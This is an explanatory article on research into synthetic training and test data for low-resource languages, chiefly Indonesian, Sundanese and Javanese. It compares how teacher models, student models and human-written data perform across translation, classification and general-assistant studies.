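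The published overlap figures are also inconsistent. Putri and colleagues report that 40% of the human set's vocabulary appears in the generated set, and 65% of the generated set's vocabulary appears in the human set. Both percentages should give the same number of shared words, but the first implies about 3,400 and the second about 4,400. The examples of local words and customs are therefore more convincing than the counts.

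### How well models answered the questions

The team tested the combined questions on three OpenAI models and nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. The scores appear only in charts, so most of the figures are approximate.

The OpenAI models averaged about 80%. Merak, with 7 billion parameters, was the best open model in Indonesian but scored below GPT-3.5. The team took each model's answer from the text it wrote, so an open model could lose marks for answering in an unexpected format.

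GPT-4 Turbo wrote or adapted 45% of the Indonesian test questions and 47% of the Sundanese ones, and the answers it gave when writing them became the answer key. Its score on the combined test is therefore not an independent measure of its knowledge.

Models generally scored 10 to 20 points lower in Sundanese than in Indonesian. The drop was especially noticeable for Merak, which had been trained for Indonesian, so learning Indonesian well was evidently not enough to do well in Sundanese. The gap was smaller for Cohere's Aya-101, whose training languages include Sundanese. Aji and Cohn still found a visible difference between Indonesian and the local languages when they tested newer models in 2025.

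Merak scored only slightly higher than MalayMistral, a model made for Malaysia, perhaps mainly because Malay and Indonesian share over 80% of their vocabulary. Putri and colleagues suggest that MalayMistral's training data may also have helped it on the Indonesian test. Its developers had used GPT-4 to write some of that data, and GPT-4 again confused two related languages, tending to produce Indonesian when asked for Malay. The developers then translated that text into Malay, but Putri and colleagues suspected that some Indonesian cultural content remained.

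Most models scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on the native speakers' questions. The difference was especially large for MistralOrca, an open model trained mainly in English. Putri and colleagues conclude that the generated questions were easier, which fits the examples about mountains and harvests. MistralOrca's developers had also tuned it on GPT-4 responses, so it may have been familiar with the kind of answer GPT-4 tends to give, and the study cannot separate this explanation from the first.

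The difference between the two sets was smaller for stronger models, particularly OpenAI's. As a result, open models trailed GPT-4 by less on the questions GPT-4 Turbo had written than on those from native speakers. A developer who tested a new Indonesian model only on the generated set would probably underestimate how much it needed to improve.

Aya's score fell sharply on the human-written questions. Putri and colleagues think this is because much of its training data was translated and relatively little came from native speakers. That is plausible, since text translated from English seldom mentions *cimol*. But Aya also differs from the other models in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translated data.

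Models did best on questions about activities and places, which the web covers well, and struggled most with food. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo did much better than the June version of GPT-4 on the human-written Sundanese questions. Putri and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models had learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI could equally have used more Sundanese web text or improved the training in other ways, and we can't tell which from the scores.

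The team also tested whether the language errors affected the scores. They corrected by hand the samples of adapted and generated questions they had checked for errors, then had models answer both versions. Correcting the generated questions made little difference to the scores. Models could apparently work out what a clumsy question meant, or recognise the right answer when it was in Indonesian. Language errors may therefore be tolerable in a multiple-choice test but much more harmful in training data, where a student model would learn to reproduce them. A high score on the generated Sundanese questions also doesn't show that a model writes good Sundanese.

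### What happened without the answer options

To test how much the answer options helped, Putri and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 of the human-written Indonesian questions without the options and judged its answers by hand. It got 75% right, compared with about 90% with the options. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

Some failures show that GPT-4 Turbo lacked local knowledge, or at least didn't recall it. When asked which song people must sing during the moment of silence at a flag ceremony, it replied that they usually don't sing. The correct answer is a hymn to the nation's heroes named after the moment of silence. The model could pick the right song when it was among the options.

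Other failures are more debatable. When asked which dishes people eat with chopsticks, GPT-4 Turbo listed sushi, ramen and other foods from Japan, Korea and China. The expected answer was an Indonesian dish such as *mie ayam*, chicken noodles. When asked where there are many villas, it named Bali but also Tuscany and Provence. The questions did not mention Indonesia, and without the answer options, only the language suggested it.

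In the first version of the paper, Putri and colleagues reported a slightly higher score of 77% and attributed 18 of the 23 wrong answers to replies that were too general and not specific to Indonesia. If all 18 had counted as correct, the score would have been 95%, higher than with the options. So most of the drop seems to come from the model failing to assume an Indonesian setting, and less from a lack of knowledge. That is still a weakness in an assistant, because someone who asks in Indonesian about noodles probably wants an answer about Indonesia. But a prompt that mentioned the country might well have fixed much of it.

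Putri and colleagues did not repeat this experiment in Sundanese, where the model would also have had to write fluently. Its difficulties with Sundanese options suggest it would have done worse.

### Why the team called it "only" a gap to GPT-4

In the limitations section of the final paper, Putri and colleagues acknowledge an objection to the newly generated dataset. Because GPT-4 alone wrote the questions, people might see it as a dataset that would "only" close the gap between local models and GPT-4. When they restate the objection a few sentences later, the dataset is instead a tool for "measuring the gap". These uses differ because developers would train a model on the dataset to help close the gap, but test models on it to measure the gap.

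They give two reasons for valuing the set anyway. First, when they ran the experiments between October and December 2023, they considered GPT-4 the only model good enough to write the questions. Second, there were no strong open models for languages like Sundanese, so an open model that matched GPT-4 would be a major achievement. They also proposed adding questions from other strong models, naming Cohere's Command-R+ and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that the test would no longer depend on a single model.

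The second reason is valid but limited. In 2023, an open model as good as GPT-4 would have served Sundanese speakers far better than any open model then available. But matching GPT-4's score on this test would be much weaker evidence of success, because the questions are easier than those written by native speakers and the answer key contains some mistakes. Putri and colleagues advise developers to report results on both the human-written and generated sets, and to use the corrected versions of the generated questions. The problem of comparing models on a test that one of them wrote extends beyond this study.

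The comparison also depends on the version of GPT-4 Turbo that wrote the questions. OpenAI shut that version off on 26 March 2026, according to a user's comment in an OpenAI forum thread, *Deprecation notice*. Developers can still test new models on the published questions, but they can't have the same GPT-4 Turbo answer new questions or write more from an improved prompt. The error rates are also for a 2023 model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes in Sundanese, but someone would have to repeat the manual check to find out how many.

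Putri and colleagues expected models to do about as well in Javanese as in Sundanese, and worse in Indonesian languages with even less text, such as Buginese and Toba Batak. Synthetic data would be most useful in those languages because native speakers who could write questions are hard to find, but this shortage would also make it hard to find people to check the data. The team recommends having models draft questions and people correct them.

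The team trained no model on the questions, so the study could not close any gap. They released both the human-written and the newly generated sets for testing only. They intended only the 1,506 adapted questions in each language for training, and they urge particular caution with the Sundanese ones, since a model trained on them could learn their errors. If the Sundanese questions contain mistakes as often as the 158 that the team checked, nearly 1,300 of them have at least one.

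## Does training on synthetic data help with a single task?

Synthetic data usually improves a small model at a single task, but the same amount of human data usually improves it more. In one set of experiments, small models trained on synthetic Indonesian data scored about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than those trained on human data. The gap in Welsh was more than twice as large. On some tasks, mostly sorting short texts into categories, a small model can outscore the model that produced its synthetic training data.

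### Translation between Indonesian and regional languages

In *Replicable Benchmarking of Neural Machine Translation (NMT) on Low-Resource Local Languages* (2023), Susanto, Diandaru and colleagues trained small translation models for Javanese, Sundanese, Minangkabau and Balinese, each paired with Indonesian. They had 13,000 to 17,000 human-translated sentence pairs for the first three languages, but only about 900 for Balinese. They then had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 more pairs per language. They asked it for "a long parallel sentence", because without the word "long" the model produced short sentences made of common words.

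They gave the extra pairs to two kinds of student. The weak student started from nothing. The strong student had already gone through pretraining on Indonesian and the regional language, including sentences with some words swapped between the two. These are their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, before and after adding GPT-3.5's pairs:

| Direction | GPT-3.5 itself | Weak student | Strong student |
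|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian to Javanese | 18.9 | 13.5 → 18.3 | 21.3 → 21.2 |
| Javanese to Indonesian | 30.0 | 12.2 → 21.4 | 26.2 → 26.2 |
| Indonesian to Sundanese | 16.4 | 13.2 → 15.3 | 18.9 → 18.9 |
| Sundanese to Indonesian | 30.7 | 13.6 → 20.7 | 28.1 → 28.4 |
| Indonesian to Minangkabau | 13.7 | 22.3 → 22.6 | 26.0 → 25.2 |
| Minangkabau to Indonesian | 28.3 | 17.5 → 25.3 | 29.8 → 30.1 |
| Indonesian to Balinese | 14.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 6.4 → 9.5 |
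| Balinese to Indonesian | 26.9 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 11.2 → 17.3 |

For Javanese and Sundanese, the strong student improved only at translating into Indonesian, which GPT-3.5 did better than the student. The student was already better than GPT-3.5 at translating into the regional languages, and there the extra pairs had no effect or slightly lowered its score. The teacher must therefore be better than the student at the task for synthetic data to help. Susanto and colleagues conclude that the effect of synthetic data depends heavily on how well the teacher translates.

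Javanese and Sundanese are weak evidence for this rule, because none of the strong student's four scores changed by as much as 0.4 points, and each comes from a single training run. Balinese and Minangkabau are more convincing. GPT-3.5 led the strong Balinese student by 9 and 16 points, and its data raised the student's scores by 3 and 6. When translating into Minangkabau, GPT-3.5 trailed the student by 12 points, and its data lowered the student's score by almost a point. Translation from Minangkabau is the one exception. The student was already ahead of GPT-3.5 and still improved slightly, but that gain is also small enough to be chance.

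The weak students fit the rule too. They gained 7 to 9 points when translating into Indonesian from Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, where GPT-3.5 had a large lead, and almost nothing when translating into Minangkabau, where it had no lead. Some of this gain may come from batch size, since the weak students' runs with synthetic data used batches twice as large.

The weak Javanese student closed 89% of its gap with GPT-3.5 when translating into Javanese and 52% when translating into Indonesian, although it gained nearly twice as many points in Indonesian. The Javanese percentage is higher only because GPT-3.5 wrote Javanese poorly, which left a smaller gap to close.

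In Balinese, a good teacher model was not enough, because the weak student model could barely translate even with 5,000 extra pairs. The strong student did better when trained on separate Indonesian and Balinese texts, with no translated pairs from people or GPT-3.5. It scored 12.7 when translating into Balinese and 18.1 into Indonesian.

In a preliminary test in Javanese, synthetic data from a teacher no better than the student did not help. Susanto and colleagues had a copy of the weak student translate Wikipedia sentences, then used the results as extra training data. The student's score fell from 13.0 to 10.4 in one direction and stayed at 12.3 in the other. GPT-3.5's translations of Wikipedia sentences raised the scores to 13.2 and 13.8, and the sentence pairs it wrote from scratch raised them to 15.0 and 17.1.

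Both directions used the same GPT-3.5 pairs, so the difference between directions probably depends on which half of each pair the student has to write. A student translating into Indonesian gets GPT-3.5's clumsy Javanese only as input and learns to write good Indonesian, while one translating into Javanese learns to write the clumsy Javanese. Back-translation, an older method, avoids this problem by starting with real text in the target language and machine-translating it into the other language. *TopXGen* (2025) points out that this requires good text in the target language, which low-resource languages lack.

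Later work with stronger models was more encouraging. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate English proceedings of the European Parliament into seven other languages. They found that such data, even when noisy, could substantially improve translation for low-resource languages.

### Causes and effects in Indonesian, Swahili and Tamil

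An early experiment with GPT-4 used XCOPA, a test in which a model reads a statement (for example, that a man wanted to save money) and picks the more likely of two causes or results. The test had only 400 human-written training examples, all in English. Whitehouse, Choudhury and Aji used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to write about 3,600 more in each of several languages (*LLM-powered Data Augmentation for Enhanced Crosslingual Performance*, 2023).

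The main student was XLM-R, an open model from Meta that most of the other experiments in this section also use. It learned from text in 100 languages and is good at classifying text, but it is not designed to write. These are the percentages of test questions that its larger version answered correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

| Training data | Indonesian | Swahili | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
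| 400 human examples in English | 69.0 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Plus ChatGPT examples in English | 76.0 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| Plus ChatGPT examples in the test language | 75.0 | 58.2 | 55.4 |
| Plus GPT-4 examples in English | 80.8 | 65.8 | 72.8 |
| Plus GPT-4 examples in the test language | 82.2 | 65.0 | 73.8 |

ChatGPT's Swahili and Tamil examples made the student worse, while GPT-4's made it better. ChatGPT's Vietnamese examples also made the student worse. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was weaker than the student in Tamil and Vietnamese, which fits the rule from translation. mBERT, an older and weaker student, improved from 45.4% to 54.6% with ChatGPT's Swahili examples.

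GPT-4's English examples were enough to produce most of the improvement. They raised the Indonesian score by 11.8 points, and writing them in Indonesian instead added only 1.4 more. In Swahili, English examples worked slightly better than Swahili ones. The student model evidently learned mainly how to do the task, as IndoBART had done with summaries. The experiment compares thousands of synthetic examples with a few hundred human ones, so it can't show which kind works better in equal amounts.

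### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

*Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for Indonesia's regional languages. The student model is given the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The team translated and adapted 50 Indonesian stories by hand, then gave them as examples to six teacher models, which each generated 1,000 stories in Javanese and 1,000 in Sundanese. For comparison, the team used Google Translate to translate 1,000 existing Indonesian stories into both languages.

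Native speakers also wrote more than 1,100 stories, but these served only as test questions. The experiment therefore compares model-written with translated training data, and leaves open how much better a student would do with stories from native speakers. These are XLM-R's average scores in the two languages, where guessing would again score 50%:

| Training stories | Number | Correct endings |
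|---|---|---|
| Indonesian originals | 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Google translations | 2,000 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2,000 | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2,000 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2,000 | 72.0% |
| Command R+ | 2,000 | 68.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,000 | 56.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,000 | 54.9% |

The choice of teacher model mattered more than whether the stories were newly written or translated. GPT-4o's stories beat the translations by about three points, but Gemma's and Mixtral's were more than twelve points worse than the translations. Llama, an open model, was nearly as good a teacher as GPT-4o.

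The advantage over translation may partly reflect the choice of topics. The teachers and the native speakers wrote about the same list of topics, such as weddings, food and farming, while the translated stories came from an older collection. About half of the test questions also came from that collection, after native speakers had corrected the translations. On those questions, the student trained on translations matched or beat the others. It fell behind only on the stories by native speakers.

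A student trained on all six teachers' stories, 12,000 in total, scored 72.5%, no better than one trained on GPT-4o's 2,000 alone. Pranida and colleagues then trained a classifier to discard bad stories, although it was right in only 68% of cases. Training on just the 1,220 stories it kept lowered the student's score by only two points.

The results were less clear when the student had to write. The team trained Sahabat-AI, the Indonesian model, to write the final sentence. In Sundanese, the student trained on translations matched the native speakers' wording slightly better on two of three automatic measures. In Javanese, the paper's text reports that translations did better, but Llama's data has the higher scores in its table. In both languages, people who compared the endings slightly preferred those from a student trained on Claude's stories to those from one trained on translations.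 A good ending can use different words from the reference, so the human preference probably deserves more weight than the automatic scores.

### The shortfall against human data

Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, compared equal amounts of synthetic and human data in eleven languages. They generated the synthetic data with four open models, a small and a large version of both Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They then trained XLM-R on 100 examples per label, either synthetic or human, for three tasks: recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant, classifying sentences by topic, and telling positive from negative opinions.

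The table shows how many F1 points lower the student scored when trained on synthetic data than on human data. Each figure is an average over the four teachers, using the best prompting method for that language. Anikina and colleagues report the German and Welsh averages, and the Indonesian and Swahili averages are calculated from their scores in the same way.

| Task | German | Indonesian | Welsh | Swahili |
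|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant requests | 2.0 | 0.9 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Topics | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| Positive or negative | −2.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
| Average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 12.9 |

For voice assistant requests, training on synthetic Indonesian data worked almost as well as training on human data, but for topics it scored ten points lower. The gap on topics was similar in German, so a lack of German or Indonesian text can't be the main cause. In Welsh, the largest loss from using synthetic data was on voice assistant requests. In German, synthetic opinions were better training data than human ones, although the student model scored no higher than 68 with either.

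These shortfalls are slightly understated because they assume the best prompting method for each language, which is known only after testing. The eleven languages did not include Javanese or Sundanese. Both have far less text than Indonesian, so the Indonesian average is probably too optimistic for them.

The prompts made a large difference. When the teachers received only a description of each label, the average shortfall was about 11 points in Indonesian and 23 in Welsh. Showing them ten human examples per label in the target language and having them reject their own bad output helped cut both shortfalls by at least half. The smaller Gemma rejected 65% of its Welsh topic sentences but only 13% of its English ones. However, Anikina and colleagues found that synthetic data in Azerbaijani and Welsh stopped helping after about 50 or 60 examples per label, while more human data generally continued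 to help.

Human data had a clearer advantage in named entity recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organisations in a text. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (Kamath and Vajjala, 2025) tested eleven languages, including Tamil, Swahili, Yoruba and Danish. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 32B each generated up to 5,000 labelled sentences per language. About 97% of GPT-4's output was in a usable format, compared with 59% of Llama's and 12% of Aya's.

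When XLM-R had no earlier training in the task, it always did best with human data. This held even for Tamil, Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu, where the supposedly human training data was generated automatically and contained errors. GPT-4's data came closest, but as few as 100 human examples could produce a better model than thousands of synthetic ones. In some languages the gains levelled off after about 1,000 synthetic examples, and in some the scores fell as more were added.

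Synthetic data could also make a model worse. Kamath and Vajjala first trained XLM-R, the student, to recognise names in a related language. It often did better in the target language before training on synthetic examples than after. The student may already have been better than its teacher at marking names, as the rule would predict, but Kamath and Vajjala did not test the teachers on the task.

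Their synthetic data also depended heavily on human data. Every request to a teacher included ten examples newly drawn at random from the human training set. A team that already had this training set would get a better model by training on it directly.

The largest shortfall comes from a harder task in Urdu, a language with over 200 million speakers but few labelled datasets. In *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification*, Mahmood, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify how two pieces of text relate, such as by cause and effect or contrast. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large wrote the synthetic examples. XLM-R scored 44.2% when trained on 69,395 synthetic examples and 66.4% when trained on 6,421 human-verified ones. Always choosing the most common relation would score 28.8%.

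Ten times as much data therefore did not make up for its lower quality, but the comparison favours the human-verified set because its examples came from the same news sites and Wikipedia as the test and went through the same labelling process. In that process, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 proposed the labels, and people reviewed only the examples on which the two models agreed.

In English, Mahmood and colleagues got the opposite result. Another student, mDeBERTa, scored 73.3% with DeepSeek's examples and 55.0% with a similar number of human ones. It would be surprising if DeepSeek wrote that much better training data than experts did. The test uses well-known *Wall Street Journal* articles, which DeepSeek may have seen in training. If so, the English result is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could do for Urdu.

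### Students that outscore their teachers

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, January 2026) reported that small models often beat the large model that had written their training data. The large model, Llama 3 70B, wrote 200 examples per label for the same eleven languages and three tasks that Anikina and colleagues had used. The small models were XLM-R and three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

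On average, the students outperformed the teacher with as few as 50 synthetic examples. In the five low-resource languages, which included Welsh and Telugu, XLM-R scored about 13 points higher than the teacher and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B about 18 points higher. In English and German, XLM-R led by 5 to 6 points and Llama by 11. XLM-R took about ten minutes of computing time to train and test, while the teacher took 15 hours just to classify the test examples.

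The size of the lead depended on the task. In low-resource languages, students led by up to 40 points on classifying voice assistant requests but by at most about 5 points on classifying topics. XLM-R didn't overtake the teacher at telling positive from negative opinions, even with all 400 synthetic examples. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to how common that task is in large models' training data, which leaves less room for a specialist model to do better.

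The comparison also favored the students. The teacher's prompt for writing training data included ten human examples of each label and an explanation of what the label meant, so the students learned the distinctions between labels indirectly from those examples. The teacher's prompt for classifying the test questions gave only the names of the labels, such as "calendar remove" or "datetime convert". A fairer test would have included the same examples in the classification prompt, which might well have narrowed the gap.

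Students trained on human data still did better once there was enough of it. XLM-R learned about equally well from both kinds of data up to around 100 examples. With 400, training on human data gave scores up to 10 points higher in low- and medium-resource languages, because the synthetic examples were too similar for adding more to help much. Training on synthetic data was also less reliable and more often produced a student that did worse than guessing.

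### How a student can learn more than its teacher knows

Random mistakes in training data tend to cancel out. Suppose a teacher model labels 100 Sundanese messages about the weather, getting 80 right and scattering the other 20 over nine wrong labels. Each wrong label appears only two or three times, so a student model that learns the most common label for such messages will get nearly all of them right. But the student will also learn any mistake the teacher makes consistently, such as always taking the Sundanese *amis* ("sweet") for its Indonesian false friend ("fishy-smelling").

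Writing an example for a given label is also probably easier than labelling somebody else's text. A teacher writing a Welsh request to turn down the volume can use words it knows well, but when it classifies a request, it has to understand whatever words the Welsh speaker chose. The rule from translation therefore needs adjusting for classification. The teacher has to be good at producing useful examples, but it doesn't have to be better than the student at the task itself.

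A model trained for a single task also has less to learn. XLM-R already learned something about each language in pretraining, so to sort requests it only has to connect that to ten labels. A few hundred imperfect examples can be enough for this, although they would be far too few for it to learn Welsh.

*Less is More* (Navasardyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this in Armenian. It studies embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and let a search program match a question with a relevant document. Gemma 2 27B translated the titles and texts of English Reddit posts into Armenian, and the student model learned to match each title with its text. The translations were so poor that correcting a sample took about 70 edits per 100 words.

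Training on 10,000 of these pairs raised the student's average score on four Armenian benchmarks from 64.3 to 76.1. Cleaner data gave the same score, while a million noisy pairs gave only 73.9. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original ones raised the score with a million pairs to 79.0. The method also worked in Georgian, an unrelated language with its own script, where 10,000 pairs raised the score on a similar benchmark from 71.0 to 76.2.

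Bad grammar did little harm to the student because a title and its text could still match in meaning. Navasardyan and colleagues had also used an automatic check to discard about half of the original two million pairs, those whose meaning had not survived translation, so the remaining errors were more in wording than in meaning. A different student, EmbeddingGemma, started out much worse in Armenian and kept improving well beyond 10,000 pairs, so the amount of data a specialist model needs also depends on how well it already handles the language.

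Training on all 3,600 of GPT-4's Tamil examples for XCOPA raised XLM-R's score, even though native speakers found most of the sample they checked impossible to understand. Whitehouse and colleagues estimate that only about 360 of the examples were sound. Those may have been enough by themselves, since mBERT got half of its total improvement from just five of them, but the larger XLM-R got only 3% of its improvement from five. Whitehouse and colleagues leave open why the other 3,200 or so did no harm.

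A student model can learn from noisy data, but only up to a point. In Pranida and colleagues' experiment, two native speakers agreed that only 54% to 56% of a sample of Llama's stories were correct, compared with 80% of GPT-4o's in Sundanese and 96% in Javanese. XLM-R still learned almost as well from Llama's stories as from GPT-4o's. The speakers found no correct stories in the sample from Mixtral, and the student trained on Mixtral's data did little better than guessing.

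Errors in synthetic data are harder for a model to overcome when it has to write text rather than classify it. In Susanto and colleagues' experiments, no translation model that initially performed worse than GPT-3.5 surpassed it after training on GPT-3.5's sentences. A classifier can ignore a wrong suffix in a Javanese message if the message is still clearly a question about the weather, but a translation model learns to write the suffix.

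## Can synthetic data make a better general assistant, and who should write it?

Synthetic data can make a small open model a better general assistant, even in Javanese, and an open teacher model can write that data about as well as GPT-4o mini. But the improvement is small compared with the remaining gap to leading proprietary models. In Tagalog, where researchers measured this gap, the best small model trained on such data scored about 25 points lower than GPT-4o.

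A general assistant is harder to build than a model for a single task, because it has to answer almost any request in fluent sentences.

### How to score a teacher

In the largest comparison of teachers, Miranda and colleagues at Cambridge tested ten in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. Nine were open models from Google, Meta, Cohere and IBM, and the tenth was GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. Each teacher produced 10,500 pairs of prompts and responses per language, a third by writing new pairs, a third by translating English prompts and answering them, and a third by answering existing prompts. The team repeated this three times. In total, they generated over 1.4 million examples and trained 240 students, most of them copies of OLMo 3 7B.

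Each teacher's score has two halves. One half rates the data on four measures:

- how varied the prompts are;
- how varied the responses are;
- how predictable the untrained student finds the responses, which serves as a sign of fluency;
- a grade from 1 to 5 from M-Prometheus, an open model built to judge text in many languages.

These measures have different scales, so the team converted each to a z-score (the number of standard deviations above or below the mean) and averaged the four.

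The other half is the share of the gap recovered by the students, averaged over tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to recognise the better of two chatbot replies. The team added the halves and converted the sum to a z-score again:

$$\text{teacher score} = z\,(\text{data quality} + \text{share recovered})$$

These are some of the results for Indonesian:

| Teacher | Grade for its text (1–5) | Share recovered by students | Teacher score |
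|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.02 | 194% | 1.15 |
| Command A | 3.90 | 186% | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.66 | 203% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 143% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.06 | 20% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.29 | 33% | 0.18 |

Aya Expanse ranked first and GPT-4o mini third on a score that combines ratings of each model's text with the test results of the student models trained on it. GPT-4o mini's students did slightly better on the tests, so Aya Expanse led only because its text was rated higher. The two measures can differ widely. In Indonesian, Gemma 3 27B's text was rated best but its students barely improved, while Llama 3.1 8B's text was rated among the worst and its students improved a great deal.

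This may be because none of the three tests grades the students' prose. Two are multiple-choice, and the mathematics test checks only the final answer, so a student could learn to write much better Indonesian from Gemma without scoring higher.

The predictability measure could also be misleading in a rarer language. A student model that is weak in Sundanese will predict good Sundanese poorly, and may do better on Sundanese full of Indonesian words.

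### Did bigger teachers do better?

The ranking by average figure across the six languages had little to do with size. The last column is the plain average of the published figures for each language.

| Teacher | Teacher score | Share recovered by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 | 95% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.706 | 110% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.595 | 72% |
| Command A (104B) | 0.546 | 85% |
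| Gemma 3 4B | 0.469 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.461 | 84% |
| IBM Granite 4.0 | 0.312 | 114% |
| IBM Granite Micro | 0.304 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.140 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.356 | 76% |

Gemma 3 4B scored higher as a teacher than Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than seventeen times as many parameters. Miranda and colleagues found that neither a teacher's size nor its own benchmark results significantly predicted its score. The study had only nine models of known size, but its results show that a developer can't choose a teacher by size alone. A teacher's ability may still matter, because the estimate for benchmark results was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

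The teachers' ranking also depends on how much weight the data ratings get. Judged by students' test results alone, IBM's small Granite 4.0 was the best teacher, but only because of Arabic, where its students recovered 157% of the gap while every other teacher's students lost ground. Without Arabic, Command A leads with 152%, followed by GPT-4o mini with 143% and Aya with 138%. Czech hardly affects the ranking, since every teacher's students recovered between 51% and 55%. So the study supports the claim that good open teachers are about as useful as GPT-4o mini, but not that they are clearly better.

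The best method also varied by teacher. In Indonesian, Gemma 3 27B scored about 1.2 when it translated English prompts or wrote new pairs, but only 0.05 when it answered existing prompts. Aya did best at answering existing prompts (1.61) and scored almost zero for new pairs. Gemma's poor result in the main comparison may therefore be due more to the mix of methods than to its ability in Indonesian.

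The wording of the prompts seems to matter a lot. The team used NLLB, a small translation model, to translate English prompts into Arabic, German and Indonesian, then had Gemma answer them. This worked no better than using NLLB to translate the original English answers too. When Gemma translated the prompts itself, its average score rose from 0.80 to 1.36. *The Art of Asking* (2025) similarly reports that rewriting prompts to suit the target language before the teacher answers them produced student models whose writing was more natural and better grounded in the local culture.

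Aya lost its lead in Indonesian when the student was the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Its score fell to −0.25, behind Gemma's 0.24. Developers would do better to try two or three teachers on a small sample than to rely on the published ranking.

### A test in Tagalog

Miranda and colleagues checked their advice on a new language by training Gemma 3 4B in Tagalog and testing it on FilBench, a benchmark centred on the Philippines that covers reading, cultural knowledge, traditional language tasks and generation.

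| Model | FilBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 74.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Google's instruction-tuned version | 55.17 |
| Student, 25,000 pairs from Gemma 3 27B | 49.73 |
| Student, 10,000 pairs from Gemma 3 27B | 49.52 |
| Student, 10,000 pairs from GPT-4o mini | 47.67 |
| Student, 10,000 pairs from public datasets | 47.24 |

Replacing the public data with data generated by GPT-4o mini changed the score by only 0.43 points. About 80% of the public data came from a dataset that was itself partly machine-made, so this isn't a clean comparison of human and synthetic data. Changing the teacher from GPT-4o mini to Gemma 3 27B added another 1.85 points.

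Miranda and colleagues credit much of that gain to matching families, since a Gemma teacher and a Gemma student probably share a tokenizer and similar training text. But Gemma may also just write better Tagalog. One of the paper's three authors, a native speaker, rated 50 examples from each teacher on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. Gemma scored 4.1 for fluency and 4.2 for cultural accuracy, while GPT-4o mini scored 2.8 and 2.7. When the same student learned Arabic, German and Indonesian, GPT-4o mini had a higher average score as a teacher than Gemma 3 27B, 1.02 to 0.81, even though Gemma matched the student's family.

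The best student model beat the one trained on public data by 2.5 points. GPT-4o led that public-data model by 27 points, so better synthetic data closed about 9% of the gap. Larger students did better but still trailed Google's instruction-tuned models from the same family.

Only this part of the study measures a gap with a leading model. The shares recovered in the main comparison refer only to the small tuned OLMo model.

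None of the languages is low-resource either. The least resourced, Indonesian and Tagalog, count as medium. Across the six main languages, teachers scored higher in those with more web text, so they would probably score lower in Sundanese. For truly low-resource languages, Miranda and colleagues recommend combining synthetic data with newly collected human data.

### An assistant in Javanese for under $50

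*Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic data in 54 low-resource languages, including Javanese and Sundanese. It used GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, as the teacher and Granite 4 Micro, an IBM model with about 3 billion parameters, as the student. Generating the data and training the student cost less than $50 per language.

The teacher wrote prompts about general and local topics, situations where someone might consult an assistant, and real web pages in the language. It then answered them, writing out its reasoning, and the student learned from both the reasoning and the answers. The teacher also translated up to 15,000 English conversations. Each language ended up with 34,000 to 50,000 examples.

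These are the results in Javanese:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (% correct) | 50.8 | 65.1 |
| Sorting sentences by topic (% correct) | 72.6 | 83.1 |
| Translation into English (chrF++) | 44.9 | 53.4 |
| Translation into Javanese (chrF++) | 27.2 | 43.8 |

The Sundanese student also improved on all four tests. Across all 54 languages, translation into the language improved most, by an average of 13 points, while general knowledge rose by less than two. Synthetic data evidently did far more to improve the student's use of a language than to teach it new facts. None of the tests covered local culture, so they didn't measure whether the student learned anything about Java.

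A native speaker of Javanese then compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 80 requests without knowing which model had written which answer, and speakers of Galician and Yoruba did the same. All three had co-written the paper, and they mostly preferred the trained model. Their preferences are better evidence of a useful assistant than the test scores, although the untrained model was a weak baseline.

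The amount of data mattered. Devine and colleagues also trained students on smaller sets, averaging 6.5 million tokens, in 14 of the languages. These students got slightly worse at translating into their languages, with average scores falling from 20.0 to between 18 and 19. The full sets, which were several times larger, raised the average to 30.7. In the Cambridge study, gains slowed after 10,000 pairs, but its languages have much more text on the web, so its students probably already knew them better.

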